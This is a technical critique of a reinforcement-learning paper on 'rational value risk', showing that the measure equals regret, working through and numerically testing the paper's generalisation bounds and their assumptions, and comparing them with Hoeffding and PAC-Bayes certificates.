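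$$\pi^{\circ} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\,Q_h^{*,\dagger}(s_h, a)\,\right],$$

where $\Pi$ is the class of policies under consideration, for example all those that a particular network can represent. An action $a^{\circ}$ drawn from $\pi^{\circ}$ is perfectly rational. If $\Pi$ contains every policy, that means any action with the highest optimal value in the deployment environment. (In their abstract the authors speak of maximising value "in the steepest direction", but no direction appears in the formula.)

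Definition 6 gives the rational value loss of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. Call it $\ell_h^{\dagger}$:

$$\ell_h^{\dagger}(s, a) = Q_h^{*,\dagger}(s, a^{\circ}) - Q_h^{*,\dagger}(s, a).$$

This loss is the expected return that the action gives up, even if the agent acts optimally from then on. It is zero for a perfectly rational action. Research on regret already had a name for it. He, Zhou and Gu (2020) call $V_h^*(s) - Q_h^*(s,a)$ the sub-optimality gap in *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, and *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses the same definition. Qian and colleagues distinguish their loss from the standard advantage function, which compares an action with the average of a policy's own choices. For an optimal policy, the two differ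 only in sign, because the average of its choices is as good as the best action.

A single loss depends on the state, so Definition 7 averages it over the states the agent reaches at step $h$ in deployment, which depend partly on the policy's own earlier actions. Definition 8 is the training counterpart. It averages the loss over all $T$ training episodes, using the state $s_h^t$ that occurred at step $h$ of each episode $t$ and the optimal values of the training environment.

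Those training states come from the whole history of learning, including early episodes in which the policy was close to random, but the action is the one the final policy would take there. The paper uses one symbol for the best action in both environments, although Definition 5 defines that action by its deployment value. Taken literally, this would allow a negative loss in training wherever the best deployment action is a poor training action. The sensible reading in training is the best action by the training values.

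Definitions 9 and 10 add up the losses over the $H$ steps to give the expected and the empirical rational value risk. With $\ell_h$, without the dagger, for the loss under the training values, they are

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}^{\dagger}\left[\ell_1^{\dagger}(s_1, a_1) + \dots + \ell_H^{\dagger}(s_H, a_H)\right],$$

$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\ell_1(s_1^t, a_1^t) + \dots + \ell_H(s_H^t, a_H^t)\right].$$

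Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}^{\dagger}$ is the average over deployment episodes in which the agent follows $\pi$, and $a_h^t$ is the action that the final policy would take in the training state $s_h^t$.

| | Which states | Which optimal values | Whose actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected risk $\mathcal{R}$ | Those the frozen policy reaches in deployment | Deployment, $Q^{*,\dagger}$ | The frozen policy's |
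| Empirical risk $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ | Those that occurred during training, under earlier versions of the policy | Training, $Q^{*}$ | The frozen policy's |

The rational risk gap is $|\mathcal{R}(\pi) - \hat{\mathcal{R}}(\pi)|$, and Definition 11 takes its limit as the number of training episodes goes to infinity.

### Why the losses add up to regret

Suppose that $\Pi$ contains an optimal policy, so the best action at a state is worth $V_h^*(s)$. All values in this derivation belong to the deployment environment, and the daggers are left off to keep it readable. By the Bellman equation, the loss at step $h$ is

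$$V_h^*(s_h) - Q_h^*(s_h, a_h) = V_h^*(s_h) - r(s_h,a_h) - \mathbb{E}\left[V_{h+1}^*(s_{h+1}) \mid s_h, a_h\right].$$

Now average over the episodes that the policy produces, and write $v_h$ for the average of $V_h^*(s_h)$. The expected loss at step $h$ is $v_h - v_{h+1}$ minus the expected reward at that step. Adding up the steps gives

$$(v_1 - v_2) + (v_2 - v_3) + \dots + (v_H - v_{H+1}) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)\right].$$

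Every $v$ between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes to $v_1 - v_{H+1}$. The last term is zero because no reward remains after the final step. What is left is the best achievable expected return minus the return the policy gets:

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_1 \sim p_0^{\dagger}}\left[V_1^{*,\dagger}(s_1) - V_1^{\pi,\dagger}(s_1)\right].$$

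So expected rational value risk is deployment regret, averaged over the starting states.

Kakade and Langford (2002) proved the general result, now called the performance difference lemma, in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. The difference in return between any two policies equals the sum of one policy's advantages over the states and actions of the other. Their version discounts later rewards, so it also covers tasks with no fixed end. This is useful because deployment, as Qian and colleagues remark, is not episodic, even though their risk sums over $H$ steps. The telescoping argument makes no assumption about how the policy picks its actions, so it also holds for policies with memory.

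In the three-label guessing task, suppose the true label is B. A policy that guesses A ten times loses 1 at each step, so its risk and regret are both 10. A policy that guesses uniformly at random has an expected loss of 2/3 at the first step. It reaches the second step with probability 2/3, so its expected loss there is 4/9. Continuing this way, the ten expected losses sum to about 1.97, which is both its risk and its regret.

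The guessing task is a little too easy as a check, because every loss in it equals the penalty the agent receives immediately. The robot in the corridor is a better test. It starts one step from the door with three steps left, and it walks away from the door all three times. The first step loses nothing, because the robot can still reach the door in the two steps that remain. The second loses 1, because it puts the door out of reach. The third loses nothing, because the door was already out of reach. The losses add up to 1, which matches the regret of $1 - 0$, even though the robot's reward was zero at every step.

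If $\Pi$ does not contain an optimal policy, the identity can fail, because Qian and colleagues define $Q^*$ as the value of the best policy in the class. Suppose a task has two steps and the class contains only two policies, "always left" and "always right". Left earns 2 at the first step and 0 at the second, while right earns 0 at the first and 1 at the second. "Always left" is the best policy in the class. But right is worth 1 more at the second step, and since "always right" is also in the class, Definition 5 makes right the rational action there. "Always left" therefore has a risk of 1, although its regret relative to the class is zero. In general, the risk is at least as large as the regret relative to the class, and can exceed it.

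### How local the measure is

The identity largely undermines the claim by Qian and colleagues that their measure takes a "local and immediate" perspective. The losses over an episode add up to exactly the return the agent failed to collect, including any it missed by not looking ahead. Suppose one action earns 1 now and nothing later, and another earns nothing now and 3 at the next step. A truly immediate measure would compare 1 with 0 and favour the first action. Rational value loss compares 1 with 3, so taking the first action incurs a loss of 2.

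Blame is assigned locally, because the loss of an action assumes optimal play afterwards. A later mistake therefore never counts against an earlier choice, which can be misleading when an agent is known to make mistakes. For example, the shortest path to a goal may run along the edge of a cliff. Every step along it has zero loss, because an agent that never makes a mistake can follow it safely. A policy that moves at random one step in twenty might do better on a longer path away from the edge. Yet all its losses on the short path would come from the random moves, and turning onto the safer path would count as a small mistake.

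Kakade and Langford's lemma holds for any two policies, so an assessor can also divide the same regret among the states an optimal policy would visit. The loss at each state is then how much the agent would gain by taking the optimal action once and then returning to its own policy. In the earlier example, where the policy keeps guessing A when the label is B, one guess of B would end the episode and raise the return from −10 to 0. This method therefore assigns all 10 points to the first step, whereas rational value loss assigns one point to each of ten steps. *Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (2021) proves a related version that measures losses against any policy that is optimal overall, even one that would act badly in states it never reaches. The choice of optimal policy can change the loss at a particular state, but not the total.

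In an appendix, Qian and colleagues define a variant of the risk that mixes the two methods, using the optimal values but averaging over the states that the optimal policy visits. They describe it as a special case of the expected risk. For the policy that repeats A, only the first guess counts, because the optimal policy's episode ends after one guess. The variant is therefore 1, while the regret is 10. An agent that enters bad states and stays in them can look much better by this variant than it is.

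### What the framing adds to regret

Qian and colleagues distinguish their approach from regret, which they describe as cumulative suboptimality in getting rewards. They argue that an agent may have learned the optimal values perfectly and still fail to act on them. This is a good reason not to judge an agent by the accuracy of its learned values, but regret depends on what the agent does, so it also rises when the agent fails to act on good values. The distinction is clearer for the cumulative regret of learning theory, which adds up the shortfalls of a changing policy while it learns. Expected rational value risk concerns one frozen policy in an environment that may be new to it.

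An assessor who wants only the total risk can calculate it from the best achievable return from the start and the policy's average return, without evaluating individual actions. In a fixed deployment environment, ranking policies by their risk is the same as ranking them by expected return.

An assessor can use the per-action account to see when the robot in the corridor went wrong, which neither the total nor the robot's rewards of 0, 0 and 0 reveal. The assessor can also bound how often an agent goes wrong. If every suboptimal action loses at least 0.1, a policy with a risk of 0.2 takes at most two such actions per episode on average. No such bound is possible in environments where losses can be arbitrarily small. He and colleagues rely on a smallest positive loss of this kind to prove that the total regret of certain learning algorithms grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps,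 where earlier results for similar problems had it growing with the square root.

Another addition is a comparison with training that, unlike the usual generalisation gap, accounts for changes in difficulty. Suppose the best achievable return drops from 100 in training to 70 in deployment, and the agent's return drops from 90 to 60. The generalisation gap is 30, but the agent is 10 short of the optimum in both training and deployment.

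### Ignorance and avoidable loss

Qian and colleagues do not separate the unavoidable part of the risk from the rest, but a split follows directly from the definitions. Let $J_M^*$ be the best achievable return in environment $M$, $J_M(\pi)$ the policy's return there, and $\pi_B$ the Bayes-optimal policy for the agent's posterior over environments. Averaging the risk over that posterior, then adding and subtracting the return of $\pi_B$, gives

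$$\mathbb{E}_M\left[\mathcal{R}_M(\pi)\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M\left[J_M^* - J_M(\pi_B)\right]}_{\text{loss from ignorance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M\left[J_M(\pi_B) - J_M(\pi)\right]}_{\text{avoidable loss}}.$$

Neither part can be negative. In the guessing task, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the labels A, B and C, the split looks like this:

| Policy | Average risk | From ignorance | Avoidable |
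|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses A | 3 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Guesses uniformly at random | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Eliminates in the order C, B, A | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Guesses at random by the square-root rule | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Eliminates in the order A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Bayesian reinforcement learning has its own names for these quantities. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) gives the same decomposition, in which a policy's Bayesian regret equals the Bayesian regret of the Bayes-optimal policy plus the policy's "Bayes-optimal regret". *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the first term, which is due to ignorance, the "minimum Bayesian regret". Because this term does not depend on the algorithm, it can measure how hard the problem is for anyone who doesn't know the environment.

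Avoidable loss can have several causes. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose using it to measure the loss from a wrong prior and the loss from approximate computation. The policy that eliminates in the order C, B, A illustrates the wrong prior, since it acts optimally given a mistaken belief about which labels are likely. They also note that it sometimes makes sense to restrict the benchmark to policies of a certain form, which can allow for an agent's lack of memory. The best policy without memory loses about 1.5, so of the 2.6 points that the repeater could have avoided, about 1.1 come from its lack of memory. The other 1.5 come from repeating a guess instead of randomising.

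The split holds only on average. If the label is C, a policy that opens with C loses nothing and the Bayes-optimal policy loses 2, so the avoidable loss would be −2.

The split also needs a posterior, and an assessor who may pick any posterior can change how much of the loss is attributed to ignorance. But the loss from ignorance has an upper limit. With three labels of probability $p_1 \geq p_2 \geq p_3$, it is $p_2 + 2p_3$, which is never more than 1 and reaches 1 when all three are equally likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a finite set of environments, the largest possible loss from ignorance equals the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can guarantee. Here both are 1, the expected loss of a guesser that tries the labels in random order. So if a guesser loses 3 points per picture on average, at least 2 of them were avoidable, whatever the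 probabilities of the labels were.

### A small gap with a large risk

Qian and colleagues prove their bounds for the rational risk gap, not for the risk itself. They describe the gap as reflecting how rational an agent is in deployment, given its behaviour in training, so the gap alone does not show how rational the agent is in deployment. An agent that guesses A for every picture of label B throughout training and deployment has a risk of 10 in both and a gap of zero. Another agent with an empirical risk of 4 and a deployment risk of zero has a gap of 4, although it acts perfectly in deployment. The random policy that Kirk and colleagues used to criticise the generalisation gap raises the same problem for the rational risk gap.

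A perfectly rational agent can have a gap even when the training and deployment environments are identical, because the empirical risk includes states from early training. Suppose half the training episodes passed through a side room that the final policy never enters, but where it would still lose 1 point. Its regret is zero, but its empirical risk and its gap are both 0.5. If training continues long enough with a policy that no longer enters the room, the early episodes become a negligible share of the average.

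The paper's experiments show that performance can improve a lot with little change in the gap. In Cliff Walking, where falling off the cliff gives a reward of −100, a standard deep Q-network had an average gap of 206.67 and an average reward of −96.34. Adding a mild penalty on large network weights raised the reward to −41.86 but lowered the gap only to 204.48. Across policies in one deployment environment, expected risk and expected return have a correlation of exactly −1, because they add up to a constant. By contrast, Qian and colleagues report correlations between the *gap* and the reward of −0.32 to −0.56 in their two test environments. Noise may account for part of the difference, but the gap and expected risk are different quantities.

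The gap was also small for an agent that had barely begun to learn in a Cliff Walking experiment, which used the variant of the risk with the optimal policy's states. The gap grew as the agent learned to stay off the cliff without finding the goal, then shrank once it could reach the goal. The paper explains that the untrained agent soon fell off the cliff, which ended the episode and left few steps over which losses could build up.

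In a summary for general readers, Qian and colleagues trace irrational behaviour mainly to deficiencies of the model and algorithm and to shifts between training and deployment. The decomposition behind this statement is a decomposition of the gap, so it leaves out whatever irrationality the agent already showed in training. To get from the gap to the risk, an assessor has to put that back:

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi) \leq \hat{\mathcal{R}}(\pi) + \left|\mathcal{R}(\pi) - \hat{\mathcal{R}}(\pi)\right|.$$

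A small gap therefore limits the deployment risk only when the empirical risk is also small. Measuring the empirical risk requires the optimal values of the training environment, which nobody can compute for large tasks, so the paper uses the agent's own learned values instead.

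## What the bounds on the rational risk gap guarantee

Bounding the deployment risk also requires a bound on the rational risk gap, which Qian and colleagues prove in three theorems. The proofs are short enough to follow step by step, and most of the constants can be given numerical values. For a small task with ten steps and four actions, the bound is several times the largest risk any policy could have in deployment.

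### Splitting the gap in two

The proof compares deployment with the training record through a third situation, in which the final policy runs in the training environment. Only the environment differs between deployment and this middle case. The middle case and the training record share an environment, but the record contains a finite sample of states that earlier versions of the policy reached, rather than the states the final policy would reach. Qian and colleagues call the first difference the extrinsic rational gap and the second the intrinsic rational gap.

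Let $\hat\pi$ be the final policy, and let $D_h^{\dagger}$ and $D_h$ be the distributions of the states it reaches at step $h$ in the deployment and training environments. For any policy $\pi$ in the class $\Pi$, let $a^{\pi}$ be the action it takes. The extrinsic and intrinsic gaps at step $h$ are

$$E_h = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_h^{\dagger}} Q_h^{*,\dagger}(s,a^{\pi}) - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_h} Q_h^{*}(s,a^{\pi})\right|,$$

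$$I_h = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_h} Q_h^{*}(s,a^{\pi}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} Q_h^{*}(s_h^t,a^{\pi})\right|,$$

where the supremum is the largest value over all policies in the class. The rational risk gap is at most $2\sum_h (E_h + I_h)$.

The factor of 2 arises because each loss is a difference between two values, and each can shift by $E_h + I_h$. The supremum is necessary because the learning algorithm used the training data to choose the final policy, so the proof must cover every policy it might have chosen. Because of the supremum, the inequality also holds if "best" means best by the training values in training and best by the deployment values in deployment, so the ambiguity in the paper's definition of the best action doesn't affect it.

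### Measuring a shift and measuring a class

To bound the extrinsic gap, Qian and colleagues measure how different two environments are using the 1-Wasserstein distance, $W_1$. This is the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Suppose a robot always starts at a door in training, but in deployment starts three metres from the door half the time. Half the probability has to move three metres, so $W_1$ is 1.5 metres.

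Together with a limit on how fast values change, this distance bounds the change in the average value. A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if its values at two points never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between the points. If the optimal value is Lipschitz with constant $L_s$ per metre, the robot's average optimal value at the start changes by at most $1.5 L_s$.

Bounding the intrinsic gap requires a measure of how easily a class of functions can fit a finite sample by accident. One such measure is the empirical Rademacher complexity. Each state in the sample is given a random sign, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and we find the function in the class whose values, multiplied by the signs, have the highest average. The complexity is that highest average, averaged over all possible signs. Suppose there are two states and the class contains all four functions with values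 0 or 1. If both signs are plus, the best function is 1 at both states, and the highest average is 1. It is 0.5 in each of the two cases with one plus and one minus, and 0 if both signs are minus. The average over the four equally likely cases is 0.5. A class with only one function has a complexity of zero, because there is no other function to choose when the signs change.

The functions here are $Q_h^*(s, a^{\pi})$, one for each policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$. Each gives the true optimal value of the action its policy takes, so the complexity depends on which policies the agent's network can represent, and not directly on the network's own value estimates.

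### Theorem 1: the cost of a changed environment

The extrinsic gap arises because the deployed policy reaches different states and because the optimal values of those states have changed. The proof separates these two causes by adding and subtracting the average deployment value over the training states.

The Wasserstein distance between the two starting distributions is $w_0$, and the largest such distance between the old and new dynamics at any state and action is $w$. The policy's state distributions differ by $w_0$ at the first step, and Qian and colleagues assume that each later step adds at most $L_p w$, for some constant $L_p$. At step $h$, the distributions are at most $w_0 + (h-1)L_p w$ apart. Multiplying this distance by $L_s$ gives the largest possible effect on the average value.

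Applying the Bellman equation backward from the last step bounds the change in the values. At the last step, the old and new values are equal because only the immediate reward remains and the theorem keeps the reward fixed. One step earlier, the value also depends on one transition, so the change in dynamics can alter it by at most $L_s w$. Each earlier step adds at most another $L_s w$, so the difference at step $h$ is at most $(H-h)L_s w$.

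Adding both effects over all steps gives Theorem 1:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} E_h \leq H L_s\left[\,w_0 + H(L_p + 1)\,w\,\right].$$

The end of the proof is a little loose. Summed over the steps of an episode, the factors $h-1$ and $H-h$ each come to $H(H-1)/2$, which the paper bounds by $H^2$. For a ten-step episode, this replaces 45 with 100.

### Theorem 2: the cost of learning from a changing policy

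The intrinsic gap also has two causes. The training states came from a series of changing policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$, and the number of training states was finite.

To handle the changing policies, the proof compares two policies by their total variation distance at the state where it is largest. At each state, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. The largest distance is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that have no action in common at some state. Assumption 4 is that if the policy changes by $d$, the average value of the states reached at any step changes by at most $L_{\Pi} d$. The remaining step is to bound the average distance between the earlier policies and the final one.

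Qian and colleagues do this through the initial policy, which they assume chooses uniformly among the actions. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds the distance between this policy and any other by $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{A}|/2}$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Assumption 5 limits each update by requiring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive policies to be at most $\alpha$ at every state. This divergence measures how surprising the new policy's choices would be to someone who expected the old one. They set $\alpha = 4\log|\mathcal{A}|/T^2$, which keeps the average distance of the updated policies from the initial one to at most $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{A}|/2}$ as well. The two bounds add up to $\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal{A}|}$. The result, $L_{\Pi}\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal{A}|}$ per step, is called the drift term below.

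The proof then deals with the finite sample. It imagines a second set of training episodes, drawn from the same distributions as the real ones. Swapping an imaginary episode with a real one makes no difference on average, so the proof can attach random signs to the differences between them, and this is how the Rademacher complexity enters. McDiarmid's inequality then limits how far the result can stray from its average. It applies to quantities that depend on many independent inputs, none of which can change the outcome by much. Here one episode out of $T$ can change the outcome by at most $H/T$. The proof applies the inequality again to replace the average complexity with the complexity of the actual sample. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the empirical Rademacher complexity added up over all the steps. Theorem 2 then gives a bound that fails with probability no greater than $\delta$:

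$$\sum_h I_h \leq 2\,\mathcal{C} + H\left(L_{\Pi}\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal{A}|} + 3H\sqrt{\log(4H/\delta)/2T}\right).$$

### Theorem 3 and its corollaries

Doubling both bounds and adding them gives the main result. Write $G$ for the rational risk gap of the final policy. Except with probability $\delta$,

$$G \leq 2HL_s\left[\,w_0 + H(L_p+1)\,w\,\right] + 4\,\mathcal{C} + 2H\left(L_{\Pi}\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal{A}|} + 3H\sqrt{\log(4H/\delta)/2T}\right).$$

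The part with $w_0$ and $w$ accounts for the changed environment, and $4\,\mathcal{C}$ is the complexity term. Multiplying out the last bracket gives the drift term and then the sampling term, the only term that contains $T$ explicitly.

Corollary 5 covers a reward that changes by up to $\varphi$ for each state and action. An optimal value at step $h$ can then change by up to $(H-h+1)\varphi$, and adding this over the steps and doubling it gives an extra $H(H+1)\varphi$. For ten steps that is $110\varphi$. A much smaller number would do, because the expected risk equals the regret. A reward change of $\varphi$ per step moves the best achievable return by at most $H\varphi$ and the policy's own return by at most the same amount, so the risk moves by at most $2H\varphi$, or $20\varphi$. (Corollary 4 puts learned values in place of the optimal ones, at the price of a term for their error.)

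Corollary 6 lets the number of training episodes go to infinity, which removes only the sampling term. Even if the environments are identical and the complexity also shrinks to zero, the bound never falls below $2L_{\Pi}H\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal{A}|}$.

### Putting in numbers

This example uses a task with $H = 10$ steps, $|\mathcal{A}| = 4$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the range the theory requires. The agent trains for $T = 5{,}000$ episodes, and the bound should hold with 95% probability, so $\delta = 0.05$. The example assumes that the environments are identical, the complexity term is zero, and $L_{\Pi} = 1$.

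The drift term is $2 \times 10 \times \sqrt{2\log 4} \approx 33.3$. The sampling term is $600 \times \sqrt{\log(800)/10{,}000} \approx 15.5$. Together they come to 48.8. But expected risk is regret, and nobody can lose more than 10 points of return in a task that offers at most 10. An agent with a perfect training record, and no change of environment at all, would get a guarantee that its deployment risk is no more than 48.8. (The *gap* can in principle exceed 10, because the empirical risk adds up losses at states that other policies reached. A final policy that would throw away all the remaining reward at every one of them could score up to 55. This doesn't help anyone who wants to limit the deployment risk.)

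The bound is uninformative at this sample size whatever the value of $L_{\Pi}$, because the sampling term alone is above 10. That term drops below 10 only after about 12,000 episodes. Even with unlimited data, the bound would exclude something only if $L_{\Pi}$ were below 0.30.

Part of the looseness in the bound could be removed with the same arguments. Total variation distance is never more than 1, so the average distance between the earlier policies and the final one is at most 1, with no assumption about updates. The proof instead uses Assumption 5 to bound this average by $\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal{A}|}$, which is 1.18 for two actions, 1.67 for four, and higher for more. The theorem would therefore be stronger without Assumption 5. The sampling term could also be tightened, because an optimal value at step $h$ is at most $H-h+1$, while the proof allows $H$ at every step.

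| Term, for $H=10$, $\lvert\mathcal{A}\rvert=4$, $T=5{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$ | As published | After tightening |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | $33.3\,L_{\Pi}$ | $20\,L_{\Pi}$ |
| Sampling | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Changed dynamics | $200\,L_s(L_p+1)\,w$ | $90\,L_s(L_p+1)\,w$ |
| Changed reward | $110\,\varphi$ | $20\,\varphi$ |

At 5,000 episodes, the tightened bound rules out some values of the gap if $L_{\Pi}$ is below about 0.07. Whether that is plausible depends on how much the agent's actions affect which states it reaches. In a ten-step tightrope walk, for example, every step on the rope earns 1 and a single wrong action ends the rewards for good. One policy never errs, and another errs with a small probability $d$ at each step. After five steps, the second policy has fallen with probability of about $5d$, and if it has, it loses the five remaining points. The two policies' average values at that point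 therefore differ by about $25d$, so $L_{\Pi}$ is 25. No ten-step task can have a higher $L_{\Pi}$, because the difference at step $h$ is at most $(h-1)(H-h+1)d$, which never exceeds $25d$ when $H = 10$.

At the other extreme, $L_{\Pi}$ is zero if actions don't affect later states, as when an agent labels unrelated pictures with one guess each. A constant of 0.07 means that replacing the policy entirely would change the average optimal value of the states the agent reaches by at most 0.07 points. The theorem can therefore give a meaningful number only when the task is almost a series of separate one-step decisions, where reinforcement learning is least needed.

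The calculation was also generous in setting the complexity term to zero. If the sampled states are all different and the agent can choose any action at each of them, as a large enough network can, the complexity at a step is half the average difference between the values of the best and worst actions. The term is 4 times the sum of these complexities over all steps, which is at least twice the empirical risk of the worst possible policy. It is much smaller when states repeat. With 48 states, each visited equally often in 5,000 episodes, and the same difference between best and worst actions in every state, it is about a thirteenth as large.

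### Do the assumptions hold?

Qian and colleagues describe Assumptions 2 to 5 as "reasonably mild" and cite earlier papers that made similar ones. Their first assumption, also borrowed from earlier work, is that the states from different training episodes are independent, which is not true in ordinary training. If a robot finds a reward on the left in its first episode, the next policy will tend to go left, and so will many later ones. McDiarmid's inequality requires that changing one episode leaves the others unchanged, but changing the first episode of a real training run could change all 5,000. The assumption would be sound for a frozen policy tested on fresh episodes, but the empirical risk uses the episodes that trained the policy.

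The Lipschitz assumption on values fails at a cliff. Two points on either side of the edge can be arbitrarily close while one is worth 10 and the other 0, so no finite $L_s$ works. On a grid, different states are at least one cell apart, so a finite $L_s$ exists, but it is large. If a state on the path is worth 10 and the neighbouring cell over the edge is worth 0, $L_s$ is at least 10 per cell. Suppose the floor in deployment is slightly slippery, so that 1% of moves end one cell away from where they would have ended in training. With $L_p = 1$, this adds $200 \times 10 \times 2 \times 0.01 = 40$ to the published bound and 18 to the tightened one.

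The assumption can fail even without a cliff, because it covers the functions $Q_h^*(s,a^{\pi})$ for every policy in the class, and a policy can switch abruptly from one action to another. If a policy turns left at one position and right a millimetre further on, and left is worth 1 and right is worth 0, the function jumps by 1 although the value of each action varies smoothly. The assumption therefore restricts the policies as well as the environment, and a policy that always takes the action with the highest learned value routinely switches abruptly.

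Assumption 3, on how state distributions drift apart, implies that the distance between the training and deployment distributions never grows if the dynamics are the same and only the starting states differ, because $w$ is then zero. But two balls released a centimetre apart on either side of a ridge can end up in different valleys. Small differences often multiply from step to step. If they double at each step, one centimetre becomes more than five metres after nine steps, and no term of the bound grows exponentially.

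Taking the worst case over all states and actions also causes a problem. If one door in a large building now opens onto a different corridor, $w$ is the distance between the two corridors, even for a policy that never uses the door.

The limit on policy change is the hardest assumption to reconcile with practice. For four actions and 5,000 episodes, $\alpha$ is about $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$. An update can then shift at most 0.033 percentage points of probability between actions, measured by total variation. At that rate, an initially uniform policy needs at least 2,250 updates to settle on one action at even a single state.

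The agent in the paper's experiments is a deep Q-network that picks actions by a softmax over its learned values with a temperature of $10^{-7}$, which makes it almost perfectly greedy. If an update moves the second-best action from 0.001 behind the best to 0.001 ahead, the divergence between the old and new policies is about 10,000, against a limit of 0.00000022. When two actions are exactly tied, the difference between their learned values can change by only about $1.3 \times 10^{-10}$ in an update without exceeding the limit. The 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use can't represent so small a change in a value near 1. Even if the agent took a random action 5% of the time, a change of preferred action would still produce a divergence nearly 19 million times the limit.

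The theorem is stronger without Assumption 5, so the tightened bound still holds when the assumption fails. The assumption explains why the drift term never shrinks. Under it, doubling the number of episodes halves the total variation distance that the policy can move in each update, so the policy still needs at least 45% of its training to settle, however long the training lasts. It would work better to assume that the policy stops changing at every state partway through training. If it stops after 500 of the 5,000 episodes, its average distance from the final policy is at most 0.1, and the drift term falls from $20L_{\Pi}$ to $2L_{\Pi}$. With further training, the term would go to zero. An assessor could check whether the policy has stopped changing by comparing saved copies of it, at least if the task has few enough states to check them all.

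### Explaining the gap without certifying it

Even when a bound's numerical value is useless, the bound can show which factors matter. Theorem 1 shows how the effect of a small change in dynamics can grow over a long episode, through both the states and the values. Theorem 2 separates the problem of having too little data from the problem of having data collected by the wrong policies. More episodes from early in training would help with the first problem but not the second.

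Qian and colleagues also derive three predictions and test them on two small grid tasks. They predict that larger environment shifts make agents less rational, and that regularisation (penalising or constraining a network's weights during training) and domain randomisation (varying the environment during training) make them more rational. None of these predictions follows from the theorems alone, though all three are reasonable, because a higher upper bound permits a larger gap without requiring one. Suppose the robot started far from its goal in training but always starts next to it in deployment. The distance $w_0$ is large, but the policy has less opportunity to go wrong than it had in training.

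The argument for regularisation also has a gap. The relevant complexity is that of the policy class, and limiting the size of a network's weights need not remove any policies from that class. A greedy policy depends only on which learned value is highest, so halving all the weights in the last layer halves the learned values but leaves every choice the same. Regularisation may well help for other reasons, for instance by changing which of the available policies training finds, but Theorem 2 does not account for that.

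Domain randomisation can likewise lower or raise the bound. If friction is 0.3 in training and 0.5 in deployment, varying the training friction between 0.3 and 0.7 may bring the training dynamics closer to those of deployment. If friction is also 0.3 in deployment, the same variation introduces a difference between training and deployment, and the bound goes up.

### Bounds with usable numbers

An assessor who can run the frozen policy again can get much better bounds. Suppose the policy from the numerical example completes 5,000 fresh episodes in the deployment environment. These episodes are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded numbers, gives 95% confidence that the policy's true expected return is no more than 0.17 below the observed average. If that average is 9.5 out of 10, the regret is at most 0.67 at the same confidence level,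 because no policy can get more than 10. The calculation involves no Lipschitz constants or complexity term, since the policy was fixed before the episodes began.

When the data used to compute a bound also help to choose the policy, the bound must include a penalty for that choice. The penalty in Theorem 2 accounts for every policy in the class. PAC-Bayes bounds, named after "probably approximately correct" learning, have a smaller penalty if the chosen policy is close to what the designer would have guessed beforehand. The designer fixes a probability distribution over network weights, called the prior, and training produces another, called the posterior, which need not come from Bayes' rule. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this approach works best when the class of policies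 is large but the good ones lie close together. The survey also notes that the basic inequality requires bounded losses and independent data, and that reinforcement learning usually violates both requirements.

The steps within an episode are plainly dependent. For this reason Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, use a version of McDiarmid's inequality for Markov chains. Let $\rho$ be the posterior, $\mu$ the prior, $\hat V$ the average estimated return, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward for one step and $\gamma$ the discount factor. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over $T$ recorded episodes,

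$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\rho}[V^{\pi}] \geq \hat V - R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma\,\tau_{\min}}{T}\left(\ln\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\delta} + \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\mu)\right)},$$

where $\Gamma = 1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots$, with one term for each of the $H$ steps.

The mixing parameter $\tau_{\min}$ reflects how many steps the process takes before its starting state has little effect. Earlier bounds of this kind required a number of samples proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$, which is 100 million for the usual discount factor of 0.99. In the new bound, this factor is $(1-\gamma)^{-1}$, or 100.

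Zitouni and colleagues built the bound into Soft Actor-Critic, a common algorithm for continuous control, and trained it on four simulated walking and running robots. Every 20,000 steps, the program collected 100 fresh episodes of 500 steps, adjusted the posterior to raise the guaranteed return, and computed a certificate with $\delta = 0.1$. The guarantees tightened during training, and the robots performed about as well as they did with ordinary Soft Actor-Critic.

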